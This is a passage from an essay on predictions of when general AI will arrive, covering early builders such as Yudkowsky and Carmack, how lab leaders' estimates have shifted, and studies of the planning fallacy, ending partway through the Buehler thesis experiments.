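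Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, still thought a mind too complex for any one project with realistic funding. He rejected the idea that a few simple principles and a lot of hardware would be enough. He planned to start with one or two full-time developers, grow to a couple of dozen staff, and release the core of the system as open-source software, so that an industry would form around it and do most of the work. He feared that nanotechnology, the construction of machines atom by atom, would lead to a war that destroyed humanity, so he aimed to finish before then, by 2010 or preferably 2005. He said this target wasn't the most likely date. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) gives his most realistic estimate in 1999 as 2020.

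Within two years the project had become much smaller and the date much earlier. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000, and added a note to his plan saying that a private team might now build the seed AI with fewer resources than he had thought. In January 2001 someone on a mailing list asked why his date for superhuman intelligence had moved from 2035 to 2025 and then to 2008. His reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), gave four reasons. The main one was that he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power it needed by three or four orders of magnitude, because he thought the brain used most of its parallel hardware to make up for very slow parts. The third reason was that nanotechnology and cognitive science had moved faster than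 he expected. The fourth was that he was now asking when he needed to act, rather than whether he would ever draw a pension.

None of the four reasons was a result from a working program, but the second could account for the new date by itself. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold saving equals ten doublings, or fifteen years, and a ten-thousandfold saving equals about twenty years. Subtracting fifteen to twenty years from 2025 gives 2005 to 2010, assuming the old date was so late because of a shortage of hardware. The fourth reason has nothing to do with the technology, since anyone who wants to be ready in time will think about earlier dates.

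In 2001, the institute estimated that its final-stage AI would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. It called this a guess, "heavily contingent on funding levels". Yudkowsky later explained that he had taken his real guess, about 2008 to 2015, and moved both ends outward until an earlier or later date seemed unlikely. A range made this way depends heavily on the first guess, so it doesn't reflect the possibility that the design won't work at all.

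The institute's work included a programming language, Flare, and several papers on how to design a mind. In 2005 Yudkowsky described a trade-off between the depth of the theory, the length of the project, the number of people, and their ability. He thought his theory was now deep enough for a few brilliant people to complete the project. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel found little sign that any of this work had been useful for building AI, although he admitted he had only skimmed some of the papers. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave up trying to build a general AI and today warns against building one.

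Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier and asks readers to treat it as another person's work. In his 2021 essay he made fun of the dates given by his younger self, "a certain teenaged futurist", but gave him some credit for being wrong plainly enough to notice. Someone who gives a very wide range around the same bad guess may never notice the error. He also wrote that he now considers it harmful to name particular years, though he conceded that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050. Garfinkel complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly accounted for these errors in his later forecasts. Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had labelled the 2001 estimate a guess and was barely an adult when he made it.

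The funding condition makes the institute's estimate hard to call wrong, because the institute stayed very small. The mailing-list post is harder to excuse. Yudkowsky didn't mention money when he called 2025 "ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity", and the Singularity had not happened by the end of that year.

### Carmack's odds for the field and for himself

John Carmack, who programmed the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, gave no date for achieving general AI when he began working on it in November 2019. In his announcement, reproduced on Willison's blog (2019), Carmack wrote that he had sometimes wondered how he would do on a problem whose solution wasn't in sight, and that he had a "non-negligible chance" of making a difference to this one.

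In an early 2023 interview with Dallas Innovates, published as *Exclusive Q&A*, John Carmack said that three or four years earlier he had put the chance of "clear signs of life" by 2030 at 50%. By that he meant a being running on computers that most people would recognise as intelligent and conscious, on roughly the same level as themselves, whether or not it had much economic effect. After three years of research he had raised the figure to perhaps 60%, and he put the chance by 2050 at 95%.

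These are odds that somebody will do it, so Carmack's forecast could come true even if his company, Keen Technologies, achieves nothing. Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate, by contrast, was for a machine that his own institute would build. Carmack gave himself much lower odds. He said it would be "incredibly hubristic" to expect to get there before OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories, and that his own bet probably wouldn't succeed. But he argued that a couple of per cent chance at something worth trillions of dollars was a reasonable bet for a man who could afford to lose. Two per cent of one trillion dollars is $20 billion, a thousand times the $20 million that investors had put into Keen in August 2022.

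Carmack told the same interviewer that he saw the project as "a decade-long task" and didn't want to use up the money in two years, according to the profile *John Carmack*. He also refused to look for products along the way. He thought the large laboratories kept passing what he called off-ramps, points where a company could stop and make a billion dollars from what it already had, and that the temptation to stop distracted them from their longer-term goal.

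In September 2023 Carmack partnered with Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023) stated their aim as a "genuine AI prototype by 2030". Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes Carmack's work two years later on a robot that played games on a real Atari console through a camera and a mechanical joystick. He thought researchers had become too comfortable with simulated games that wait for the program to make its move. The experiment is a long way from a being that most people would take for an equal, but 2030 hasn't arrived, and Carmack put the chance of success by then at 60%. He put the chance by 2050 at 95%, so if 2030 passes without success, by his own figures he should still be about 88% sure of seeing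 it by 2050.

### Is the program small?

Carmack thinks one person could write a general AI because the human genome is so small. A person's DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information. He puts the part that describes the brain at about 40 megabytes, loosely written, which is a third of the size Turing guessed for his program. Those instructions produce some 86 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections. Carmack concludes that a modest amount of code, run on a very large scale, is enough for intelligence. He expects it to take a few tens of thousands of lines, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome web browser. He points out that the core code of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is only thousands of lines long, though it relies on large libraries that other people wrote. He thinks about half a dozen insights are still missing.

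Yudkowsky had used the genome in the same way in 2011, in a live debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later printed in a book of their exchanges. By then he no longer thought that a mind had to be the largest program ever written. He also argued that people and chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design, so a small improvement in the design must have made a huge difference in ability. He pictured a small team having a few deep insights, going down "into their basement" and coming out with a program that could rewrite itself.

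Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and what he called content, the many things a system has to know. Garfinkel argues that events since then have fitted Hanson's view better. Enormous amounts of computing power and data have been central to recent progress in AI, and he thinks the picture of a few programmers in a basement came from a time when people improved AI by writing code, not by training it. GPT-3's core code, for example, would fit in a short book, but anyone who typed it in would have a program that could do nothing until they spent millions of dollars training it.

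The genome comparison is similarly incomplete. A newborn has the whole genome but can't do an office job, because most of what an adult knows comes from twenty years of experience. The genome's length also doesn't show how many earlier designs natural selection eliminated.

Carmack can accept most of this. He describes both brains and current AI systems as simple programs run at massive scale. At the time of the interview, he estimated that the largest models had about 500 times fewer connections than the brain, though he thought the true gap was much narrower because brains are slow and wasteful. He expected suitable hardware to be fairly common within a decade. But if scale matters that much, a lone programmer might write the code and still be unable to pay for the computers to train it.

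*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, estimates how much computing power it would take to train a human-level AI. Byrnes isn't building one, and says he desperately hopes that the people trying to will keep failing until someone knows how to make it safe. He thinks today's language models need so much computing power and engineering because they lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that the brain has. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with broadly the same structure. He regards it as one learning method that people apply to everything from vision to running companies. Nobody knows how that method works, but he guesses that if someone found out, a single gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch.

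Byrnes also gives the smallest estimate of labour. He thinks that once a system of the new kind did anything impressive, making it far more capable than people in practically every field would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. He contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which, by his count, researchers (most of them AI systems) put in millions of person-years to make the same advance.

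An obvious objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would have found it by now, given the rewards. Byrnes admits that hugely profitable technologies rarely go undiscovered for long after they become possible. But he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases, and points to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that no one had solved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof that is short and elegant in hindsight can still take many people a very long time to find.

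That reply allows the program to be small, but it takes away the reason for expecting one soon. Suppose the finished code is 30,000 lines long and a careful programmer completes 50 lines a day. The writing takes 600 working days, or about two and a half years. If researchers find one of Carmack's six missing insights every two years, the insights take twelve years, and if they find one every ten years, they take sixty. The program's length doesn't help determine which rate is right. Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years also leaves out the search for the new method, since it starts only when the method is already doing something impressive. His guess for the whole wait is 5 to 25 years, or 2030 to 2050, and he adds "who knows really". Even that range is open to doubt, since neuroscientists have worked on the cortex for generations without agreeing on what its layers do. Someone who sets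 language models aside needs a separate reason to expect the new method within a decade.

### Five, ten or even twenty years

The same belief led Sutton to a longer estimate. In July 2026 he left Keen with a colleague, Khurram Javed, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that current deep learning needs "fundamentally new ideas and a thorough reworking". According to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture*, the company aims to build an agent with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that runs on 20 watts and learns and plans as it operates. A human brain uses about the same amount of power.

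Sutton would start such an agent with no human knowledge. He has argued for years, most famously in his essay "The Bitter Lesson", that building in knowledge by hand, as Cyc's staff did, holds AI back in the long run. In his design, the agent notices a feature of its surroundings and sets itself the goal of bringing it about. It learns a skill for doing so, then learns what usually follows when it uses the skill. With enough of these skills and predictions, it can plan in large steps, for example judging whether it would be happy in a certain job without working through every movement of every day. All its parts keep learning, whereas developers normally train a language model first and then keep its parameters fixed while people use it.

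A week after the announcement, Sutton told a conference in Shanghai that the design was complete in theory but that nobody could build it yet. He said general AI might take five, ten or even twenty years (Hu, 2026, *AI Should Evolve on Its Own Like a Baby*, in Chinese), which would mean 2031, 2036 or 2046. Even 2031 is later than the 2030 target he had shared with Carmack, but that target was for a prototype showing signs of life, a lower standard than general AI, so he may not have changed his mind. His estimate is less specific than Carmack's, although he has worked on the problem for far longer.

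### Builders who kept going

Ben Goertzel has spent nearly thirty years on successive versions of one project. In the late 1990s he co-founded a New York company, later named Webmind, to build a thinking machine out of many interacting software agents. It grew to more than a hundred employees and closed in 2001, when the dot-com crash cut off its funding. He continued with a smaller company, Novamente, then with OpenCog, an open-source system begun in 2008, and most recently with a redesign called Hyperon. In a 2006 talk he argued that ten years would be enough to reach the Singularity, the point at which machines far surpass people, if people really tried. In 2024 he thought human-level AI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years, the same range that *Life* magazine had attributed to Minsky in 1970.

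The ten years ended in 2016, but Goertzel can fairly say that nobody gave the project the effort he had asked for. Still, a builder who has run short of money once should expect to run short again, so an estimate that assumes ample funding isn't much use for predicting when the work will be finished.

Jeff Hawkins, known for the PalmPilot handheld computer, founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the cortex learns and to build machines on the same principles. This is close to the research that Byrnes thinks could succeed suddenly. According to Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed predictions, Hawkins gave an estimate that year of no more than fifteen years, though the wording is doubtful. Twenty-one years later, the work continues at a non-profit and hasn't produced a machine with general intelligence.

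Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, began his reasoning system, NARS, in the 1980s. He defines intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge, time and memory are all insufficient. By that definition, a finished system might know very little at first and would need to be taught, like Turing's child machine. Wang could therefore complete his design and still have to teach the system for years before anyone could compare it with an adult.

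Peter Voss started a small company in 2001 to build a general AI. Some years later, he turned its technology into a product that answered telephone calls for businesses, the kind of diversion Carmack wanted to avoid. He then returned to general AI with a new company. Selling a product can fund a small team for decades, but the team then spends part of that time serving customers.

Arthur T. Murray, a hobbyist in Seattle, claimed that he had already built programs that could think. He wrote them by himself, some in the programming language Forth, and spent decades posting about them to internet discussion groups under the name Mentifex. Few readers agreed with his claim, but he decided for himself what counted as finished, so he could say he was done at any time.

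| Builder | Estimate | What he meant to build | Team and money | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 2001: between 2005 and 2020, probably 2008 or 2010, depending on funding | A self-improving AI that surpasses people | A small private team at a non-profit institute | Has given up building and warns against it |
| Goertzel | 2006: ten years, with a serious effort; 2024: perhaps three to eight years | Human-level AI and beyond | Over a hundred staff at Webmind; smaller teams afterwards | At work on Hyperon |
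| Hawkins | 2005: up to fifteen years (doubtful wording) | A machine that works on the principles of the cortex | Numenta, a small private company | Work continues in a non-profit |
| Carmack | About 2019: 50% by 2030; 2023: 60% by 2030 and 95% by 2050 | "Signs of life" of general AI, by anyone | A small company with $20 million | Keen continues without Sutton |
| Sutton | 2023: a prototype by 2030, with Carmack; 2026: five, ten or even twenty years | An agent that learns everything from its own experience | Two founders | Oak Lab is a few months old |

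### The projects nobody recorded

These men were already well known, wrote a great deal, or refused to stop. Someone who announced a five-year project on a forum, lost interest in the second year and let the web page lapse would have left no record. As in the field's early years, people who expected a long wait may also have written less about it, which would leave mostly short estimates on record.

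Collections of old predictions add to the selection bias. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 statements by 30 people. It includes a statement only if someone notable made it and its deadline passed unmet. Readers can't calculate a failure rate from such a list, because the 44 misses could be most of the predictions people made or a tiny fraction of them.

The lists can also alter what people said. Boys Who Cried AI puts Yudkowsky's 2001 estimate in quotation marks but changes the wording, leaves out the condition about funding, and gives the predicted year as 2010, although his range ran to 2020. Garfinkel, who was much more careful, attributed the remark about the basement to Yudkowsky and Hanson's 2008 blog debate, but it comes from their live debate in 2011.

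## How have the founders of the large AI laboratories revised their estimates?

DeepMind began with less money than Carmack's company. Demis Hassabis recalled in a conversation at Stanford, published by McDowell (2026), that its entire early funding was a couple of million dollars and that the founders took no salary. In 2010 they told puzzled investors that they would first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. TIME's *Demis Hassabis* describes their schedule as a 20-year plan ending in AGI, which would mean 2030 if counted from 2010. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* traces the 20-year figure to a prediction by Shane Legg.

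Hassabis's team designed its first program to learn the video game Pong from the pixels on the screen. For what felt like six months, the program couldn't win a single point, and Hassabis wondered if they had started ten or even twenty years too soon. Then the program won a point, and before long it was winning whole games. In 2024 he said the 20-year plan was on track, and he has said much the same since.

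### Legg's date and the curve behind it

Legg published a prediction before DeepMind existed. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) recorded it as human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% confidence interval from 2018 to 2036. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that his prediction had not changed. He described it as a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened.

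In a log-normal distribution, the long tail puts the median later than the mode and the mean later still, and the median wait is the cube root of the mode times the square of the mean. From the start of 2012, Legg's mode was 13 years away and his mean 16, so his median was

∛(13 × 16²) ≈ 14.9 years

away, or about the end of 2026. The year he became known for, 2028, was the average of his curve, and the even-odds point came slightly earlier. He wasn't entirely consistent, though. When someone asked him in 2011 for the years by which he was 10%, 50% and 90% sure, he said 2018, 2028 and 2050. The curve reaches 90% in 2036.

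Legg said in a 2023 interview that he first formed these beliefs around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would make it increasingly valuable to find learning methods that could use them. He reasoned that during the 2020s people would be able to train a model on more data than a person encounters in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI. The transcript is in The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models with Shane Legg*.

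The details were less accurate. According to Al Fin, Legg expected computers that performed 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020, but none topped the public ranking of supercomputers at that speed until 2022. In 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a system that had learned basic vision, sound processing, movement and language. By the end of 2019 separate programs could do each of these. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that captioned images, chatted, played games and moved a robot arm, came out in 2022 but didn't process sound. If Gato is generously counted as a proto-AGI, it arrived two or three years later than Legg predicted.

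Even so, Legg's forecast is unusually well suited to testing. He publicly gave a year, a spread and a condition before deep learning had its first big successes, and he hasn't moved the date as the deadline approached. Goertzel can say that nobody funded his project properly, but Legg has had Google's money behind him since 2014. There is still some selection bias, since many people were naming dates in 2009 and we remember Legg's because it still looks plausible. The outcome in 2028 won't settle the matter by itself, because his own curve left a 36% chance that the year would end without AGI, and he told the interviewer that he wouldn't be surprised if it did.

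A forecaster can keep the same date for fifteen years and still have changed his mind a great deal. If Legg had learnt nothing since 2011 except that AGI hadn't arrived, his curve would now have a median of about 2031 and put the chance of arrival during 2027 at only 14%. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at about 65%, so he must have seen a lot of encouraging evidence since 2011.

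Part of the difference may be in the wording. In 2011 Legg was forecasting "human level" AGI, a term he called rather vague, and he now attaches the date to minimal AGI. If he originally meant something closer to full AGI, which he now expects three to six years after the minimal kind, then his forecast has moved later by that much. He has also distinguished inventing AGI from using it. ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024) reported that in March 2024 he stood by even odds for 2028 but thought practical deployment was "decades away", because AI had to become cheaper and robotics had to mature. Someone who says that general AI will take decades might mean its deployment, and so might not disagree with him.

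### Hassabis's moving window

Hassabis has given many more estimates. In May 2023 he thought AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away", according to Fortune (2023). In autumn 2024 he estimated ten years, and by January 2025 about three to five. In December 2025 he gave a longer estimate of five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide, and he repeated it at Davos the following month.

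In May 2026, Demis Hassabis told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030, though 2029 now seemed possible. At Stanford that week he said 2030, plus or minus a year. By October his estimate was two to three years, and he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was "updating nearer and nearer". By then he no longer ran DeepMind day to day. Exame (2026) reports that a change announced in August made him its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist.

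Outlets disagree about how he reached this estimate. The *Journal* gave his earlier 2026 estimate as three to five years, while The Free Press Journal (2026) cites longer ranges he gave at Davos and at a summit in India in February, and calls the exact path disputed. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports that he gave roughly 50% odds by 2030. Most of these figures are compatible. Three to five years from May 2026 is 2029 to 2031, or 2030 plus or minus one year, and someone who gives even odds by 2030 may well say he "expects" it then. Only his estimate from the previous winter, five to ten years, doesn't fit.

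### Altman's vanishing milestone

When Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI in December 2015, they wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. By May 2023, Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. In September 2024, Altman wrote that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might arrive in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032.

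In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Later that year he began to treat AGI as already passed. He told an interviewer that the term was underdefined, and that he wished everyone could agree that we had "whooshed by" AGI and were moving on to superintelligence. *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (Marcus, 2026) includes the exchange because the same interviewer put Altman's suggestion to Hassabis.

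OpenAI has one dated goal, announced in October 2025, which is to build a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman added that the company might totally fail to meet it. The date is a target, not a median forecast, and OpenAI will presumably be the first to judge whether it has succeeded. But the goal is much more useful than a statement about knowing how to build AGI, because people can ask OpenAI to demonstrate the researcher once the deadline has passed.

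### Amodei's two or three years

Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, said in August 2023 that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person, even in an hour-long conversation. In October 2024 he described something far more demanding, "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and could work on its own for days or weeks. He thought it could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer.

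At Davos in January 2025 he again estimated two to three years, this time for AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", according to The Free Press Journal. A year later he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away. But in February 2026 he was 90% sure of getting there within ten years, which left a 10% chance that it would take longer.

### Longer estimates from people who know the work

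Several people with comparable experience expect a longer wait. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for a decade, wrote in October 2024 that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, which he noted was close to Altman's few thousand days. But he thought it could easily take much longer, because in AI it almost always does. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company on the belief that language models can't reach human-level AI and that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves. His record on specific predictions is mixed. In 2022 he said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, but GPT-4 got this right in 2023.

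Sutskever has become more cautious. In July 2023, while still at OpenAI, he co-wrote an announcement that superintelligence could arrive within the decade. In November 2025, when he was running his own company, Safe Superintelligence, he estimated that a system that learns as well as a person and goes on to surpass people was 5 to 20 years away. He was struck that models did so well on tests but generalised so badly outside them, and thought the field needed new ideas more than bigger computers.

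Andrej Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He meant a system that could do any economically valuable mental work at least as well as a person. He had taken a nearly perfect ride in a driverless car around 2014, and his five years leading Tesla's work on self-driving cars had taught him how long it could take to turn a good demonstration into a reliable product. He thought AI agents lacked several things, including the ability to keep learning from what they were told. Early in 2026 he wrote that coding agents had basically not worked before December and basically had since. He didn't give a new date for AGI, although one of his reasons for expecting it to take a decade had weakened in a couple of months.

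François Chollet, by contrast, has shortened his estimate. He designed the ARC tests, puzzles that are easy for people and meant to be hard for programs that rely on what they have memorised, and had been one of the best-known sceptics of language models. In 2025 he said that he had cut his estimate from ten years to five because newer systems had begun to adapt to problems they hadn't seen. His new estimate is about 2030, close to Hassabis's. Chollet will consider AGI to have arrived when nobody can invent tasks that ordinary people find easy and machines find hard. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, thinks AGI is decades away, according to Fast Company Middle East.

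| Who and when | Words | What he meant | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | Human-level AGI | 2025–2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | About 65% before 2028 | Minimal AGI | By the end of 2027 |
| Hassabis, May 2023 | "A few years, maybe within a decade" | AGI, not defined further | By 2033 |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | Three to five years | The same | 2028–2030 |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Five to ten years | All human cognitive abilities, plus physical skill | 2031–2036 |
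| Hassabis, May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | "Really general" AI | 2029–2031 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Two to three years | Human-level cognition | 2028–2029 |
| Altman, May 2023 | Conceivable within ten years | AI above expert level in most domains | By 2033 |
| Altman, September 2024 | Possible in "a few thousand days" | Superintelligence | 2030–2032 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | A target of March 2028 | An automated AI researcher | 2028 |
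| Amodei, August 2023 | Two or three years | Passes for a well-educated person for an hour | 2025–2026 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Two to three years | Better than almost everyone at almost everything | 2027–2028 |
| Amodei, January 2026 | As little as one to two years | Powerful AI | 2027–2028 |
| LeCun, October 2024 | Several years if not a decade, perhaps much longer | Human-level AI | About 2034, with a long tail |
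| Karpathy, October 2025 | About a decade | Any economically valuable mental work | About 2035 |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | Learns as well as a person, then surpasses people | 2030–2045 |
| Chollet, 2025 | About five years, down from ten | No easy human task defeats it | About 2030 |

### Whose date has moved?

Dividing the change in the predicted date by the time between two statements shows whether a forecast is receding. Someone who always says "ten years" scores 1, someone who keeps the same date scores 0, and a negative score means that the predicted date has moved earlier.

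The middle of Amodei's range was early 2026 in August 2023 and mid-2027 in January 2025. It moved 17 months later in 17 months, which is a score of 1. In January 2026 it was still mid-2027, so his score for that year was 0.

How much Hassabis has revised his estimate depends on the starting date. Between December 2025 and October 2026, the middle of his range moved from mid-2033 to early 2029. That change, four years earlier in ten months, gives a score of about −5 and made headlines. But the middle of his range was already early 2029 in January 2025, and over the 21 months to October 2026 it moved about three months later. Compared with DeepMind's original plan, his date has moved about a year earlier in sixteen years.

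Sutskever's estimate has moved later, since his new range starts about when the decade he mentioned in 2023 ends. Chollet's has moved several years earlier. LeCun, Karpathy and Altman haven't given enough comparable numbers to tell whether their estimates have moved, in Altman's case because he has named a different milestone nearly every time.

### Why the dates moved

The obvious explanation for these revisions is new evidence. Between September and December 2024, OpenAI showed that it could train language models to reason through hard problems step by step, with surprisingly good results in mathematics and science. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all sounded more confident within weeks. Hassabis gave similar reasons for his revisions in 2026. He told Axios that coding agents were making his engineers much more productive, and that he was surer the industry had found the right technical path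 because AI agents were starting to work.

Evidence doesn't explain every revision, though. Hassabis nearly doubled his estimate during 2025, even though AI was improving. His remarks at Davos suggest that he had a harder goal in mind. He wanted a system with all the cognitive abilities of people, "and I mean all", including the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart. He also wanted physical intelligence, such as the body control of an elite athlete, where he thought robotics was still far behind. Four months later, at Stanford, he described AGI without mentioning athletes and said it was about four years away. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, compared the two statements and agreed with the more cautious one. I think he is right that they conflict if they describe the same system, but they probably describe different ones.

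Amodei moved his date back by 17 months, but he also changed what he was predicting, from a machine that could keep up with a person in an hour's conversation to one that outperforms almost everyone. This change makes his forecasting look worse than it was, since the earlier forecast arguably came true on time.

Incentives may also have influenced the estimates. Hassabis has admitted choosing some of his words to push governments to act. At Stanford, he said that some of his peers sounded far too certain, and that raising money might be one reason. The timing of some estimates fits that explanation. Altman published his estimate of a few thousand days nine days before OpenAI announced $6.6 billion in new funding.

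A constant incentive to sound optimistic can't explain why an estimate changes, and it certainly can't explain why one gets longer. Some founders also have the opposite incentive. LeCun and Sutskever both run companies whose investors are betting that the leading laboratories have missed something, so it suits them to say that today's methods will fall short. If we discount Altman's claims because of his interests, we should discount theirs too and judge all three by their arguments.

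Money can also change how long the work takes. Hassabis said that if he could have waved a magic wand, researchers would have built AGI together in something like CERN, the shared European physics laboratory, and it might have arrived ten years later. Instead, chatbots turned out to be good business, which started the fiercest competition he has ever seen. By his account, that competition may have shortened the work, which a forecaster in 2010 could have failed to predict even with a perfect understanding of the science.

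### Has it already arrived?

Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among the executives who claimed in September 2026 that AGI had arrived. Legg, as CNA reported, called such claims premature.

Legg's test for general intelligence requires a system to pass a broad set of tests of what people can typically do, and then to withstand other people's attempts to break it. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Patel records him saying in 2023 only that these people should make a deliberate effort to find ordinary tasks where the machine fails. According to The Decoder, he has since made this stricter, so that teams with access to every detail of the system should search for months and find nothing. No model could meet that standard in the week it came out, however good it was.

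Hassabis had already rejected the idea in January, when the interviewer told him that Altman wanted to declare AGI passed. "Absolutely not," he said, adding that nobody should turn AGI into a marketing term and that the systems of the day were nowhere near it. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew before one of Einstein's discoveries and seeing whether it makes the discovery itself. The Free Press Journal describes this test with a 1911 knowledge cutoff and general relativity as the discovery, while Exame gives a 1901 cutoff and Einstein's results of 1905. Most people would fail either version, so this is a test for full AGI. A machine could fail it and still be what Legg means by minimal AGI.

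OpenAI's own standard also makes the claim hard to defend. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. AI research is economically valuable work, and OpenAI's target for automating it is still March 2028. Anyone arguing that research is an exception, and that machines already do most other work better than people, would have to show this occupation by occupation, and much of that work is manual.

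## Why do people underestimate how long their own projects will take?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the American military's research agency that became a paper in 1979. They thought scientists and writers were notorious for underestimating how long their projects would take, even after earlier ones had run late.

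People can estimate how long a project will take from its steps, its staff and the problems they expect, which is called the inside view, or from how long similar projects took, which is called the outside view. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on the inside view even when they know how similar projects turned out, and that this makes their estimates too short. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, nobody goes on strike and the weather holds. Each problem may be unlikely, but if there are ten and each has a 10% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Planners who know this often add extra time, but they usually stay too close to their original estimate.

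### The textbook that took eight years

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls putting together a team in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After a year of weekly meetings, they had an outline and a couple of chapters. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers clustered around two years, and all fell between one and a half and two and a half.

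Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how long similar teams had taken from the same point. Fox said that about 40% of them had never finished. He couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years, or any that had taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. Yet a few minutes earlier his own written estimate had been in the same range as everyone else's.

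The team discussed this briefly and carried on as before. They finished eight years later, after Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used the textbook.

Kahneman says the accuracy of Fox's figures was a fluke and doesn't prove that the outside view works. Fox was also relying on memory. But a lack of information doesn't explain the team's short estimate, because Fox had the information and didn't think to use it. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) attributes such mistakes to a strong tendency to treat every problem as unique. The team had also judged its speed from the chapters it had already written, which turned out to be easier than the rest. Dreyfus had accused AI researchers of something similar in 1965, when he warned them against judging the distance to general intelligence from their success on easy cases.

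### Thirty-seven theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested the idea on 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honours theses. An interviewer telephoned the students and asked each for a best estimate of when they would submit, and for the dates if everything went as well or as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

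| Prediction | Average days from the call | Share of students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual time | 55.5 | |

Fewer than half the students met even their worst-case date. The average delay leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so it is an underestimate. But students who predicted a longer time generally took longer (the correlation was 0.77), so their estimates were informative even though they were too short.

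To check whether the students were only saying when they hoped to finish, the researchers asked another 104 students to name tasks they meant to complete in the next week. Telling some of them that the purpose was to test their accuracy made no difference. On average, the students were 74% sure of finishing their academic tasks on time, but 37% of them did.

In another experiment, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 7% were about past projects. They could remember past delays when asked, but they tended to blame their own on temporary causes specific to one project, and gave more lasting reasons for their friends' delays. A student who thinks last term's essay was late because his computer broke will see no reason to allow more time for this term's.

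The researchers then tried to make students use their own track records. They gave 123 students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished such work. A third group did the same and also worked out the finish date their usual habits implied for this assignment, then described how they might end up finishing on that date.

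| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by predicted time | Average error, early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 days |
| Applied it to this assignment | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 days |

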